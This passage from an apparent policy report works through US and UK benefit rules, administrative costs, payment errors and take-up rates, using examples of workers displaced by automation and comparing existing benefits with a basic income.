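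For the colleague in Illinois, three months of SNAP are worth $918. After that, the colleague must complete 80 hours of approved activity a month to keep the $306 monthly benefit, which works out to $3.83 an hour, about half the federal minimum wage. The same hours would also keep Medicaid, which could be worth much more to someone with a chronic illness. But hours spent applying for jobs do not count by themselves under the Medicaid rule, although unemployment insurance requires the same person to apply for jobs in the first six months.

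A half-time college course satisfies the Medicaid requirement, but a separate SNAP rule excludes people aged 18 to 49 who study at least half-time unless they meet an exemption, such as working 20 hours a week. A 45-year-old who goes back to college to leave a shrinking occupation could therefore keep health insurance but lose food assistance.

CMS is also inconsistent about what counts toward the $580 work test, describing it in one place as earnings and in another as income. Arizona's highest unemployment payment is $320 a week, or about $1,387 a month, which is low enough for Medicaid and far above $580. A worker who receives that payment could pass or fail the work test, depending on whether the state counts unemployment benefits.

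Medicaid and SNAP both have exceptions to their work requirements for places with few jobs, but these could easily miss workers displaced by automation. States may excuse Medicaid recipients in counties where unemployment is at least 8%, or one and a half times the national average. SNAP's threshold is higher. If AI removes office jobs across the country and national unemployment rises to 7%, few areas may qualify, even if a payroll manager has almost no chance of finding similar work. The exceptions also do not prevent mistakes. PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* describes someone the state wrongly removed from Medicaid at renewal after they reported being unemployed.

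A 22-year-old graduate who has never had a job can claim even less. Every state's unemployment insurance requires past earnings or hours of work, so the graduate doesn't qualify. A graduate living alone could receive SNAP for three months, a total of $918, but would then need 80 hours of activity a month to keep receiving it. One who lives and shares meals with their parents may not get even that, because SNAP then counts the parents' income.

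### The same three people in Britain

In Britain the manager can claim new-style jobseeker's allowance, the contributory benefit for unemployed people. Claimants need a fairly short record of recent work. Their savings, previous earnings and partner's pay do not affect the claim. Everyone aged 25 or over gets £95.55 a week, a rate the UK government proposed (*Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027*, 2026) and later confirmed (*Benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027*, 2025). The allowance lasts six months, so the manager receives about £414 a month and £2,484 in total.

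This is why British benefits replace so little of a middling or high salary. In a review of working-age benefits, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) estimates that a single worker without children on average earnings would keep 13% of their in-work income after losing their job. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 55% for people with a long enough work record. The review describes the system of 2022–23, but the structure has not changed since.

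Ministers plan to merge the contributory benefits for unemployed people and for people too ill to work into a new, time-limited unemployment insurance. In the UK Parliament's *Employment and Support Allowance* (2026), a written answer of 23 November, the government said it was still deciding who would qualify and had not assessed the effects, so someone made redundant in late 2026 cannot plan around the new insurance.

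After six months the manager's only general option is Universal Credit, but the couple are ineligible because their £20,000 in savings is above the £16,000 limit. Spending the extra £4,000 would not help, because the partner's earnings would reduce their standard allowance to zero. The allowance for a couple is £666.97 a month and falls by 55p for each pound of take-home pay. A couple without children or a health condition that limits their ability to work have no work allowance, so the reduction starts from the first pound. The partner takes home about £2,093 a month, which produces a reduction of £1,151. Any take-home pay above about £1,213 a month would be enough to remove the whole allowance.

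The single colleague does far better. Universal Credit pays a single person aged 25 or over £424.90 a month, plus help with rent. Jobseeker's allowance doesn't add to this, because each pound of it reduces Universal Credit by a pound. If the colleague pays £600 in rent and the local limits allow the full amount, support comes to £1,024.90 a month. It can continue for the whole two years, for a total of £10,198 in basic allowance and £14,400 in rent support.

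People usually wait five weeks for their first Universal Credit payment, because officials assess a full month of income and then take up to a week to pay. They can ask for an advance, but they must repay it from later payments. The wait can be longer if the last salary payment arrives after the claim begins. The colleague's final month of take-home pay is about £2,453, and deducting 55% of that, £1,349, would wipe out the first month's Universal Credit. Someone with no savings could then go more than two months between their last wage and their first benefit payment. The IFS lists such waits among the important practical details that discussions of benefits often neglect.

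The colleague must also look for work and show evidence of it. While it lasts, a full sanction for failing to comply takes £13.90 a day from a single person aged 25 or over, which is nearly all of the basic allowance, but it doesn't reduce the rent support. Looking for a job counts as an activity under the British condition, unlike under the SNAP limit, and Universal Credit has no fixed end date for people who comply.

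A British graduate with no work record cannot claim the contributory allowance, but can claim Universal Credit, which pays single people under 25 £338.58 a month. British rules treat an adult who lives with their parents as a separate family, so the parents' income and savings make no difference. Over two years, a 22-year-old who lives with well-off parents and has never paid tax or national insurance contributions gets £8,126, compared with £2,484 for the payroll manager, who paid both for twenty years.

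### Savings limits and withdrawal rates

The capital test in Universal Credit also reduces payments to people with between £6,000 and £16,000 in capital. Officials assume that every £250 above £6,000, or part of £250, brings in £4.35 a month. That is a return of about 21% a year, far more than any savings account pays, so the rule makes more sense as a way of making people live partly on their savings than as an estimate of interest.

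Savings of exactly £16,000 are treated as an income of £174 a month, so the single colleague with that amount would receive £850.90 a month (£1,024.90 minus £174). With one more pound of savings they would receive nothing, not even help with rent. Paying ordinary bills would soon bring them below the limit, so the gap in support might last only a month. Redundancy pay can make it much longer, since it adds to savings just as the salary stops.

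Income has a gentler effect, but it still reduces the gain from a new job. Suppose the colleague finds work at £1,500 a month, half the old salary. Above about £1,048 a month, income tax takes 20 pence of each additional pound and national insurance takes 8 pence. Universal Credit then falls by 55% of the remaining 72 pence, or 39.6 pence. The colleague keeps 32.4 pence, so the effective marginal tax rate is 67.6%.

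For a full month's work at £1,500, the colleague earns £1,373 after tax and still receives about £270 in Universal Credit. The total of £1,643 is £618 more than the benefit alone. Many people who lose a skilled job to automation may end up in work that pays much less, and Universal Credit at least tops up their wages, but unemployment insurance stops when they take a full-time job at almost any wage.

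A basic income would remove the 55% withdrawal rate, but the Institute for Fiscal Studies notes that the taxes needed to fund it would undo the gain in work incentives. Those taxes would also fall on people like the manager's partner, who now keep 72 pence of each extra pound because they earn too much to claim.

### Two years on existing benefits or a basic income

A basic income of $1,000 a month is a convenient comparison for the United States. In Britain, the standard single rate of Universal Credit, £424.90 a month, is close to the basic income of about £400 that the Institute for Fiscal Studies costed. The American amount is much more generous, so only comparisons within each country are useful. In the table, the American manager and colleague live in Illinois, the single American and the graduate do not complete 80 hours of approved activity a month, and nobody receives a sanction.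 The figures exclude health insurance and rent support, and count each payment in the month it covers, even if it arrives later.

| Monthly amount | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–24 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | | |
| Manager with partner and savings | $2,721 | $2,721 | $0 | $0 | $16,328 |
| Single colleague, no savings | $2,721 | $2,721 | $306 | $0 | $17,246 |
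| Graduate, never employed | $306 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $918 |
| Basic income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $24,000 |
| Manager's lost wage | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $144,000 |
| **United Kingdom** | | | | | |
| Manager with partner and savings | £414 | £414 | £0 | £0 | £2,484 |
| Single colleague, no savings | £425 | £425 | £425 | £425 | £10,198 |
| Graduate, never employed | £339 | £339 | £339 | £339 | £8,126 |
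| Basic income | £425 | £425 | £425 | £425 | £10,198 |
| Manager's lost wage | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £72,000 |

In Illinois, unemployment insurance at first pays much more than the basic income, replacing 45% of the manager's wage, against 17% for $1,000 a month. This difference could decide whether the couple can keep paying the mortgage while the manager looks for work. Total payments from the basic income would exceed the insurance total only in month 17, compared with month 21 in Massachusetts and month 4 in Florida. In most of these states, a manager who expects to find a similar job within a year should prefer the insurance, while one whose occupation has permanently disappeared should prefer the basic income.

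In Britain the manager would be slightly better off with the basic income even in the first month, because the contributory allowance is so low. But the basic income of £425 a month is only 14% of the lost wage. It would reach people whom the capital and household tests exclude, though it would leave them far below their old standard of living. IFS suggests instead paying more, perhaps in proportion to past earnings, in the early months of unemployment, when people are least able to cut committed spending.

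The comparison also makes the basic income look better for the couple than it would be. Before the manager lost the job, they would each already have been receiving it, and they would have been paying higher taxes to help fund it. Their income would still fall by the manager's whole wage, less the tax on it. They would gain a payment that continues from month 7, regardless of the partner's salary or the £20,000.

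The British colleague could lose from the change. If the government abolished Universal Credit to pay for the basic income, that person would still receive the equivalent of the basic allowance, without the job-search condition or the five-week wait, but would lose the £600 a month for rent. Over two years the loss would be £14,400, unless the government kept a separate housing benefit, which would need its own means test. The American graduate, at the opposite extreme, would receive 26 times as much from a basic income as from the existing system. The three-month limit on SNAP accounts for just over a quarter of the difference, and the rest comes from the gap between the basic income of $1,000 a month and the SNAP payment of $306.

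## Administrative accounts: what it costs to run each kind of payment

A basic income would spare laid-off workers most of the paperwork described above and spare officials the work of checking it, which supporters count as a saving. *Administrative efficiency* (2022), a book chapter that argues for a basic income in Britain, describes it as simple to run and free of the error and fraud that come with means tests. Official accounts confirm that means-tested benefits cost much more to run than simpler payments, but the difference would come to very little per person if a government shared it among everyone.

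### Three payments from one agency

The US Social Security Administration offers the fairest comparison because it runs three payments through the same offices. Pensions for retired workers and survivors depend on past earnings. Disability insurance also depends on a work record, and goes to people whose health prevents them from working. Only Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the benefit for poor people who are disabled or old, has a means test.

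SSI cost $5.0 billion to run in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026). The agency's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) gives running costs for calendar year 2025 of $4.3 billion for pensions and $7.0 billion for pensions and disability insurance together, which leaves $2.7 billion for disability insurance.

| | SSI | Disability insurance | Pensions |
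|---|---|---|---|
| Means test | Yes | No | No |
| Disability test | For most recipients | Yes | Rarely |
| Running cost | $5.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Recipients | 7.3 million | 8.2 million | 62.3 million |
| Running cost per recipient | $685 | $329 | $69 |
| Running cost as share of spending | 7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

As a share of spending, SSI costs more than twenty times as much to run as the pensions. This is partly because SSI payments are smaller. The average recipient gets about $9,000 a year and the average pensioner about $23,000, so the same administrative cost is a larger share of an SSI payment. Per recipient, which is a better measure, SSI costs ten times as much to run.

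Disability assessment explains some of the remaining gap. When a claimant's medical records are inadequate, state officials can buy an examination. According to the Social Security Administration's *FY27 Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, they did so in 35% of cases in the 2025 fiscal year, at a cost of $386 million across the agency's disability programmes. Disability insurance requires disability assessment but no means test, and costs $260 more per recipient to administer than a pension.

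About 84% of SSI recipients are blind or disabled. If assessing each of them also adds $260, disability accounts for around $220 of SSI's average cost of $685. Subtracting that and the $69 it costs to administer a pension leaves about $400 per recipient, or $2.9 billion a year, for the means test and anything else specific to SSI. The estimate is rough because many of the agency's staff work on several programmes, so Social Security Administration accountants divide shared costs by formula. SSI may also attract more unsuccessful claims, which cost money to process without adding recipients.

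The means test is expensive because officials must keep repeating it. They can work out a pension once and then adjust it for inflation, but they must recalculate SSI every month from a person's income, savings and living arrangements. The Social Security Administration also expected to complete at least 2.6 million wider eligibility reviews in the 2026 fiscal year, more than one for every three recipients.

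*SSI Is 5% Of SSA Payments But Takes 35% Of SSA's Budget* (2021), a blog post quoting a Forbes article, attributes the percentages in its title to a witness who testified at a Senate hearing in September 2021 for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO's written testimony for the hearing, *Supplemental Security Income* (Curda 2021), contains neither percentage, so the witness probably gave them in spoken remarks.

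Newer figures still support the claim. The agency's administrative budget for fiscal year 2025 was $14.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The $5.0 billion spent on running SSI was 35% of that, while SSI made up about 4% of the benefits the agency paid.

### What the checks save

Some of this administration pays for itself. Congress provided $4.6 billion for running SSI in the 2025 fiscal year, of which about $1.4 billion was for reviews and other work to prevent wrong payments, according to the Social Security Administration's *Supplemental Security Income Program*. The Social Security Advisory Board's 2009 *Statement on the Supplemental Security Income Program* cites an agency estimate that each dollar spent on reviews saves $10 in benefits. By that estimate, a government that kept the means test but cut the reviews would lose money.

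Abolishing part of the test can also cost more than it saves. At the time of the board's statement, SSI paid less to people who received free food or housing, for example from relatives. To apply this rule, officials had to find out who lived in a home, what it cost to run and who paid the bills. Dropping the rule would have saved about $70 million a year in administration and added $1.2 billion in benefits, or $17 in added benefits for each dollar saved.

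The extra $1.2 billion would have gone to poor people who were disabled or old, so it would not have been wasted. But cheaper administration is a weak argument for abolishing a means test because, as this example shows, the test saves taxpayers far more in benefits than it costs them in officials' wages. A better argument is that recipients would get more money and no longer have the burden of complying with the test.

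The agency's budget does not include that burden. If each SSI recipient spends ten hours a year on forms, bank statements and telephone calls, their time would be worth about $530 million at the federal minimum wage, more than a tenth of the official running cost. The ten hours is an assumption, and the figure leaves out people who apply unsuccessfully and those the paperwork deters from applying.

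### Payment errors

SSI overpaid recipients by about $4.6 billion in the 2019 fiscal year, or 8.13% of what it paid. This rate was higher than in the Social Security Administration's other programmes, according to Curda. GAO's *Supplemental Security Income* (2015) states that the programme's complexity adds to both running costs and potential overpayments.

Some overpayments would happen even if every recipient were honest and every official competent. SSI pays on the first of the month, before anyone knows what income the recipient will have that month. The Social Security Advisory Board gives the example of someone who inherits $5,000 on the 23rd. The inheritance makes that person ineligible for the whole month, so the payment they have already received becomes an overpayment.

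To reduce such errors, the agency bases most payments on income two months earlier. April's income determines June's payment, provided the recipient reports any change by 10 May and an official enters it in time. This makes payments more accurate under the rules but less useful to the recipient, because someone whose hours fall in April has to wait until June for the extra help.

Most overpayments occur because recipients do not report a change. In the 2007 fiscal year, the largest causes were money in financial accounts, at 19% of overpaid benefits, and wages, at 18%. The Social Security Administration says savings above the limit are now by far the biggest cause. In August 2025 the agency began checking the bank accounts of all new recipients aged 65 or over before paying them, and in April 2026 it extended the checks to blind and disabled people. It expected the 2025 change to uncover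 another $262 million in improper payments.

An overpayment usually becomes a debt, often after the recipient has spent the money. Curda reports preliminary findings that people in Ticket to Work, a scheme that helps disability claimants find jobs, were twice as likely to be overpaid as similar people outside it. Experts and officials told the GAO that fear of such debts discourages people from working. A displaced worker who relies on temporary jobs would also have a changing income, which a monthly means test handles badly.

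SNAP has similar problems. The Department of Agriculture estimated that states overpaid by 9.26% and underpaid by 1.67% in the 2024 fiscal year. These errors include mistakes by caseworkers and by households that misunderstand the rules, and most are not fraud.

The 2025 budget law that tightened SNAP's work requirements also raised the states' share of the program's administrative costs from 50% to 75%, starting in October 2026. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to save the federal government about $25 billion over eight years, which implies total administrative costs of roughly $12 billion a year. Taxpayers as a whole save nothing, because the states pay instead. From October 2027, most states with error rates of 6% or more will also have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits.

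These two changes give states conflicting incentives. A state that is short of money has a reason to employ fewer caseworkers, just as the new work rules require more checks. But if overworked staff make more mistakes, the state may have to pay for part of the benefits. One cheap response is to demand more documents from applicants, which reduces errors by making them do more of the work.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid Universal Credit by 9.7% in 2024–25. For the state pension, which has no means test, the figure was about 0.1%.

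A basic income would remove errors about recipients' savings, partners and job searches. Some errors about income would remain, because the government would still have to tax the money back from high earners. Someone who hides earnings from the benefit office today could hide them from the tax office instead, and would gain more if tax rates were higher. However, a wrong tax bill would not stop the monthly payment to someone without work.

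### How small a basic income the savings would fund

The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If the government abolished SSI's entire administration and divided the $5.0 billion among them, each would get $18.52 a year, or $1.54 a month.

Doubling SSI's running cost to $10 billion probably leaves more than enough to cover Temporary Assistance for Needy Families and the earned income tax credit, which are also means-tested cash programmes. The table includes SNAP's $12 billion running cost because a basic income might replace that programme too.

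| Running costs abolished | Saving per year | Monthly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | $5.0 billion | $1.54 |
| All means-tested cash benefits (generous estimate) | $10 billion | $3.09 |
| The same, plus SNAP | $22 billion | $6.79 |
| Needed for a basic income of $1,000 a month | $3,240 billion | $1,000 |

The largest of these savings would fund less than 1% of a $1,000 basic income. Even closing the entire Social Security Administration, including the part that pays pensions, would save only $4.41 a month per adult.

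British figures support the same conclusion. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that a basic income of about £400 a month for working-age adults would cost more than £200 billion a year, so each £1 billion of savings would fund at most £2 a month. In 2018, when Universal Credit was new and had few claimants, the National Audit Office estimated that it cost £699 per claim to run. Even at that rate, running about seven million household claims would cost £4.9 billion, enough to fund a basic income of just under £10 a month.

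These sums still overstate the savings, because a basic income also costs money to run. The American pension, at $69 per person a year, is a reasonable guide to that cost. About 200 million adults receive neither a Social Security pension nor disability insurance, and administering payments to them at that rate would cost $13.8 billion a year. That is more than the generous estimate of the savings from abolishing the administration of all means-tested cash benefits. A basic income should cost less per person to run than a pension, since nobody has to calculate entitlements from decades of earnings. If it cost half as much, the bill would be $6.9 billion, and the net saving, including SNAP, would be about $15 billion a year, or less than $5 a month for each adult.

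New schemes also tend to cost more to run at first. According to the Social Security Administration's *Administrative Expenses*, disability insurance spent 10.3% of its total outlay on administration in 1959, when it was three years old, compared with 1.7% now.

### What an unconditional payment still needs

*The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (De Wispelaere and Stirton 2007) sets out three tasks that any welfare scheme must perform: define who is entitled, identify those people, and get the right payment to them. A basic income makes the first two tasks much easier but does not eliminate them.

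A government has to set residence rules for entitlement, including how soon after arrival an immigrant qualifies and whether a citizen who works abroad for six months keeps the money. SSI recipients lose their payment for any month they spend entirely outside the United States. In January 2026 the Social Security Administration expanded its use of border records to check some citizens as well as non-citizens. A basic income with a residence rule would need similar checks for the whole adult population.

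Officials then need a register of residents that records deaths and changes of address, and includes people with no job, tax record or benefit claim. De Wispelaere and Stirton point out that a government cannot know whether everyone receives a universal payment unless it monitors the payment. The workers most likely to drop off the register are probably those who move often or have no fixed address, and some of them will have lost their homes along with their jobs.

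Deaths add to the cost of an automatic payment because it continues until someone stops it. In one small set of searches, the Social Security Administration found death records for 222 people who had been paid an estimated $10.5 million in benefits after they died. That is about $47,000 each, or almost four years of a $1,000 monthly basic income.

Payments also need protection from thieves who try to redirect them to their own bank accounts. Social Security claimants who want to change their bank details by telephone must now use a security PIN or visit an office, and the agency checks new accounts in real time. These precautions have little to do with means-testing, so a basic income would need them too. It would also need arrangements for people who don't have bank accounts or cannot manage their own money.

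The largest remaining cost could come from benefits that a basic income does not replace. A basic income of $1,000 a month would slightly exceed the maximum individual SSI payment of $994, so a government might close SSI, although some disabled people have extra costs. With a basic income of $500 a month, the government would have to keep SSI as a top-up or cut the incomes of disabled people with nothing else to live on. If it kept SSI, it would still have to run the disability assessment and the means test for much the same people.

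Housing support creates the same difficulty in Britain. If the government keeps means-tested help with rent, the single colleague in the earlier example must still report earnings and savings every month. Officials would no longer have to check job searches, but they would still do most of the work of checking claimants' finances.

### Participation income and the return of the caseworker

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise that would keep conditions but abolish the means test. His participation income would pay the same amount to everyone who contributes to society through a job, study, care for relatives or approved voluntary work. People who are sick, disabled or unemployed but available for work would also qualify. For someone whose occupation has disappeared, this looks more suitable than a rule that counts only paid work and job applications.

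De Wispelaere and Stirton argue that the compromise fails when put into practice. They examine three ways of writing the rule. The first requires at least ten hours a week of listed activities, such as employment, university study or care for a parent. This rule is clear, but it excludes people who train outside a university or look after a neighbour, and people could set up bogus charities to qualify. The second covers any "appropriate socially valued activity", which leaves caseworkers to decide what society values. The third uses a detailed table of approved activities, which would be long, hard to understand and never complete.

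Checking compliance is harder still. Employers and universities keep records, but nobody reliably records who looks after a parent with dementia, or for how many hours. Officials could visit homes, which would be intrusive, or accept people's word, which would make the condition easy to evade. They would also have to choose a fair penalty for anyone who broke the rules. De Wispelaere and Stirton cite evidence that most sanctions in Temporary Assistance for Needy Families are for missed appointments and badly completed forms, and that some families lose their whole grant as a result.

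They conclude that a government has three options. It can enforce the condition weakly, which makes the payment almost a basic income. It can restrict the approved activities to those that are easy to check, which turns the scheme into workfare (benefits in return for work or preparation for work). Or it can enforce a broad condition strictly and accept a heavy burden on officials and claimants. Supporters of a basic income would choose the first option and supporters of work requirements the second, so the political agreement that makes the idea attractive may break down when the rules are written.

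The argument is strongest for activities that leave no records. Payroll, college and disability records could confirm that most adults qualify without a form, so the cost would depend on how many people those records missed. Large-scale automation would increase that number, because each person who left a payroll without another job would have to show a caseworker that they were looking for work, caring for relatives or volunteering.

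## Take-up statistics: how many entitled people do not receive their benefit

Administrative accounts leave out people who qualify for a benefit but never claim it. In Britain, around four in ten working-age families entitled to means-tested support may not claim it. An automatic basic income would reach most of these families, which is one of the best practical arguments for it. But nobody can count them directly, and many are better off than the families who do claim.

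### How a take-up rate is built

Payment records show how many people receive a benefit, but no office keeps a list of everyone who is entitled to it, so the Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) describes its take-up rates as estimates only. To estimate how many people are entitled, researchers usually start from a household survey, apply the benefit's rules to each family's reported circumstances, and count the families that would qualify.

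Errors in the number of recipients or the number of entitled families distort the take-up rate. Suppose 1,000 families are entitled and 700 of them receive the benefit, so the true rate is 70%. If 100 of the 700 don't mention the benefit to the interviewer, the measured rate falls to 60%. If another 200 families hide savings that disqualify them, the model wrongly counts them as entitled, and the rate falls to 50%. If the model leaves out entitled families, the measured rate is too high.

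Surveys also tend to reach too few claimants. The Family Resources Survey, the source of most British estimates, counts about 30% fewer Universal Credit recipients than official records do. In the example, a survey that counted 490 of the 700 recipients and all 300 non-claimants would give a take-up rate of 62%. If it missed the same share of both groups, the rate would still be 70%.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) avoids part of this problem by counting recipients from its own records and using the survey only to estimate how many entitled people receive nothing. DWP's *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025) acknowledges that the survey may contain far too many or too few of these people, and that reweighting cannot correct this.

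The take-up rate also depends on the period over which recipients are counted. DWP's official rate averages the number of recipients over the year, while DWP's *Analysis of households potentially eligible for Pension Credit* counts anyone who received the benefit at any point in the year. If 100 people lose their jobs on the first day of the year and half of them wait six months to claim, the first method gives a take-up rate of 75% and the second gives 100%. The first is more useful here because a family that goes six months without support has a serious problem even if it eventually claims.

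DWP also measures take-up by expenditure, which is the share of the total money due that people receive. If someone entitled to £100 a week claims and someone entitled to £20 does not, take-up is 50% by caseload and 83% by expenditure. British rates are usually higher by expenditure than by caseload, which suggests that people with larger entitlements are more likely to claim.

### Working-age benefits in Britain

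No official take-up rate exists for Universal Credit, the benefit most British workers without savings would depend on after losing a job. In October 2025, *Income-related benefits*, published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), said the department was "unable to estimate UC take-up rates at present". DWP was developing a measure but could not finish it while the department was still moving people from older benefits to Universal Credit.

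The best substitute is *Unclaimed Support* (Popova, Vella and colleagues, 2026), which combines the Family Resources Survey with UKMOD, a public model of British taxes and benefits, to estimate take-up from 2008 to 2023, except for two years without data. Take-up of working-age benefits was around 65–70% until 2015 and then fell to about 60% by 2023, with a brief recovery in 2021. The regression sample in the appendix gives lower levels of 58% in 2008 and 53% in 2023.

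Universal Credit replaced six benefits with one monthly payment, and its designers expected the simplification to raise take-up. These figures show no such rise, but they also don't show that Universal Credit caused the fall. The estimates combine it with the six older benefits because the survey does not show whether an eligible family would have had to claim Universal Credit or the older benefits. Job-search and other work-related conditions also became stricter over the same years.

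Popova and colleagues tested whether take-up fell because different kinds of people had become eligible. Compared with 2008, eligible people in 2023 were more likely to be disabled or to live in social housing, and their entitlements were larger. All of these are associated with higher take-up, which would have risen by about 5 percentage points if people had claimed at the same rate as similar people did in 2008. Instead it fell by 5 points, mainly because people with the same characteristics had become less likely to claim, especially couples and people with higher incomes. The method cannot separate the effects of stricter rules, stigma and poor information.

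The downward trend is more reliable than the level. From 2019–20, the survey's producers used official records to correct respondents' answers about their benefits. This should have raised measured take-up, yet it was lower in 2023 than before the change. The measured level could still be too low. If the survey leaves out 30% of claimants but no non-claimants, a measured rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 68%.

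As a check, the researchers counted people who reported receiving a benefit although they were ineligible according to the model. For working-age benefits, their number equalled only 3–6% of the eligible population. The check cannot detect the opposite mistake, in which a family seems eligible because it did not report its savings. That mistake would make take-up look lowest among better-off families, who are more likely to have savings.

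### Pension Credit

The size of these errors is easier to judge for Pension Credit, which tops up poor pensioners' incomes, because the government estimates its take-up. Popova and colleagues put take-up at 40–50% for most of the period. The official estimate was 65% in 2022–23, according to DWP's *Income-related benefits* (2024), and 62% in 2023–24, according to the CSPA, an association of current and retired civil servants.

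The survey includes 27% fewer Pension Credit recipients than official records do. Correcting for this alone would raise a measured take-up rate of 45% to at most 53%, still about ten points below the official rate. The researchers suggest that unreported savings and the model's assumptions also contribute to the gap. The official rate is the better guide to the level of take-up, but even at that rate, more than a third of entitled pensioner families do not receive the benefit.

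Safir's *Call for a National Entitlements Take-Up Strategy* (2026) still quoted the 62% as the current figure in November 2026. DWP has since published estimates for 2024–25, to which a minister referred MPs on 30 November (UK Parliament, *Pensioners*, 2026). These cover the first winter in which the government limited winter fuel payments to pensioners on Pension Credit and a few other benefits. That change prompted a rush of Pension Credit claims, and the 62% figure does not reflect its effect. Applications then fell by 34% in 2025–26, to about 211,000, according to Workplace Journal's *Pension Credit applications see sharp annual decline* (2026).

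Pensioners do not need to look for work to receive Pension Credit, and their incomes usually change little from month to month, yet take-up is low. This suggests that some people entitled to Universal Credit would still not claim it if its job-search condition were dropped.

### Child Benefit before and after 2013

Child Benefit is Britain's closest equivalent to a basic income, though only for families with children. Until 2013 it paid a flat amount for each child whatever the parents earned. HMRC, the tax authority, put take-up at 96% in 2010.

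In January 2013 the government introduced a tax charge on families that received Child Benefit and had one parent earning more than £50,000. The charge took back 1% of the benefit for every £100 above that level, so a parent on £60,000 had to repay all of it. Child Benefit remained formally universal but had become income-tested for higher earners. By HMRC's count, take-up later fell to 88%. Popova and colleagues estimate a larger fall, from 95% in 2008 to 79% in 2023.

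The comparison is useful because the income test was new, while the payment and the way of claiming it stayed much the same. Take-up also fell most where the charge applied. Among the quarter of eligible families with the highest incomes, it dropped by more than ten percentage points in 2013. Among the other three quarters of families, it stayed above 90% until 2021 and then fell slightly.

But it is weak evidence that means-testing causes hardship. A parent on £70,000 who stopped claiming lost nothing in cash, because the family would have had to repay it all. Some parents did lose protection for their state pension record, which a claim for a child under 12 can give to a parent who stays at home.

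The change matters more if the high earner later loses the job. Before 2013, the family would already have been receiving Child Benefit when the salary stopped. Now a family that never claimed, or gave up its claim, has to apply then and can backdate the claim by only three months. An income test on high earners therefore removes one of the main advantages a universal payment would give them.

A basic income that people had to claim could also fail to reach everyone. Child Benefit was universal, simple and well known, but only about 95% of eligible families received it. With the same take-up, a basic income could miss more than two million British adults.

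### Take-up in the United States and other rich countries

American take-up varies more between programmes than British take-up does. The Department of Agriculture estimates that 88% of eligible people received SNAP in the 2022 fiscal year. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that about four in five eligible workers receive the earned income tax credit. Most estimates of take-up for Supplemental Security Income fall between half and two-thirds.

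Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) has by far the lowest take-up rate. The Department of Health and Human Services estimated that about a quarter of eligible families received it in the late 2010s, compared with roughly four-fifths for the programme it replaced in 1996. Another common figure, that TANF reaches about 21 of every 100 families in poverty, counts all poor families, many of whom are not eligible under their state's rules, so it is not a take-up rate.

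| Benefit | Estimated take-up | Period |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| SNAP | 88% | 2022 |
| Earned income tax credit | about 80% | Recent tax years |
| Supplemental Security Income | about 50–65% | Various years |
| TANF | about 25% | Late 2010s |
| **United Kingdom** | | |
| Child Benefit (official) | 88% | Published 2024 |
| Housing Benefit for pensioners (official) | about 80% | 2022–23 |
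| Pension Credit (official) | 62% | 2023–24 |
| Working-age means-tested benefits (Popova and colleagues) | about 60% | 2023 |

The SNAP figure predates the work requirements in the 2025 budget law, and a future rise in it would not necessarily mean that more people were receiving the benefit. Someone who fails to meet a new condition is no longer entitled, and so is no longer counted among either the entitled or the recipients. If a government excluded every eligible person who was not claiming, take-up would reach 100% although nobody would receive any more money.

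Neither country is unusual. Ko and Moffitt's *Take-up of Social Benefits* (2022) compared programmes in 20 high-income countries. According to Popova and colleagues' summary, take-up was above 80% in fewer than a fifth of the programmes and 40% or lower in almost a quarter. Countries measure take-up differently, so small differences between them mean little, but measurement error is unlikely to explain such a widespread pattern. Take-up is also incomplete in social insurance and universal schemes, though it is worse in means-tested ones.

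### How much money goes unclaimed

The largest British estimate is that more than seven million households in Great Britain would miss out on £24.1 billion in 2025–26 (Ghelani, Godoy and Hession, 2025, *Missing Out 2025*). It comes from the consultancy Policy in Practice, which sells benefit calculators and software that helps councils find people who are not claiming, so the firm gains when customers think the problem is large.

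The total also includes non-cash support called "social tariffs", which are cheaper broadband and water for people on low incomes. These account for many of the missed claims, but a household that misses a broadband discount usually loses far less than one that misses Universal Credit.

The unclaimed amount rose from £17.3 billion to £20 billion on the items that the firm measured the same way in both years. Unclaimed Universal Credit accounted for £2.1 billion of that increase. It grew by 23.4%, which implies a current total of about £11 billion. Ghelani and colleagues attribute most of the overall growth to the expansion of Universal Credit and to wider eligibility for a discount on energy bills, so the increase doesn't show that people have become less willing to claim. Universal Credit has no official take-up rate, so nobody can check the £11 billion against government figures.

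For Pension Credit alone, the CSPA reports that an estimated 1.2 million older people missed out on £2.5 billion in 2023–24, or about £40 a week each. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* gives a separate figure of £3.7 billion for money that people could have received if they had given the department correct information. That figure excludes money lost by people who never apply.

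Unclaimed sums can understate the loss to a family, because one benefit often gives access to others. In 2023–24 pensioners on Pension Credit received three cost-of-living payments, of £301, £300 and £299. Someone who did not claim £2 a week of Pension Credit lost £104 over the year, as well as the £900 in cost-of-living payments.

### Who does not claim, and why it matters for professionals

Low take-up does less damage if the people who do not claim are mostly those who need little help. Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory predicts this self-screening, and Popova and colleagues find some support for it. Lone parents, disabled people and single pensioners claim more often than other eligible people, while those with higher incomes or more education claim less. In 2023, take-up of working-age benefits was 24 percentage points lower in the top income quarter of eligible people than in the bottom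 quarter. Researchers have found broadly similar patterns in Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands.

The appendix to *Unclaimed Support* gives the characteristics of working-age benefit claimants and eligible non-claimants in 2023, based on the head of each family.

| Head of family | Share of non-claimants | Share of claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Has higher education | 26% | 12% |
| Owns home | 38% | 14% |
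| In work | 50% | 32% |
| Unemployed | 11% | 6% |
| Disabled | 10% | 32% |

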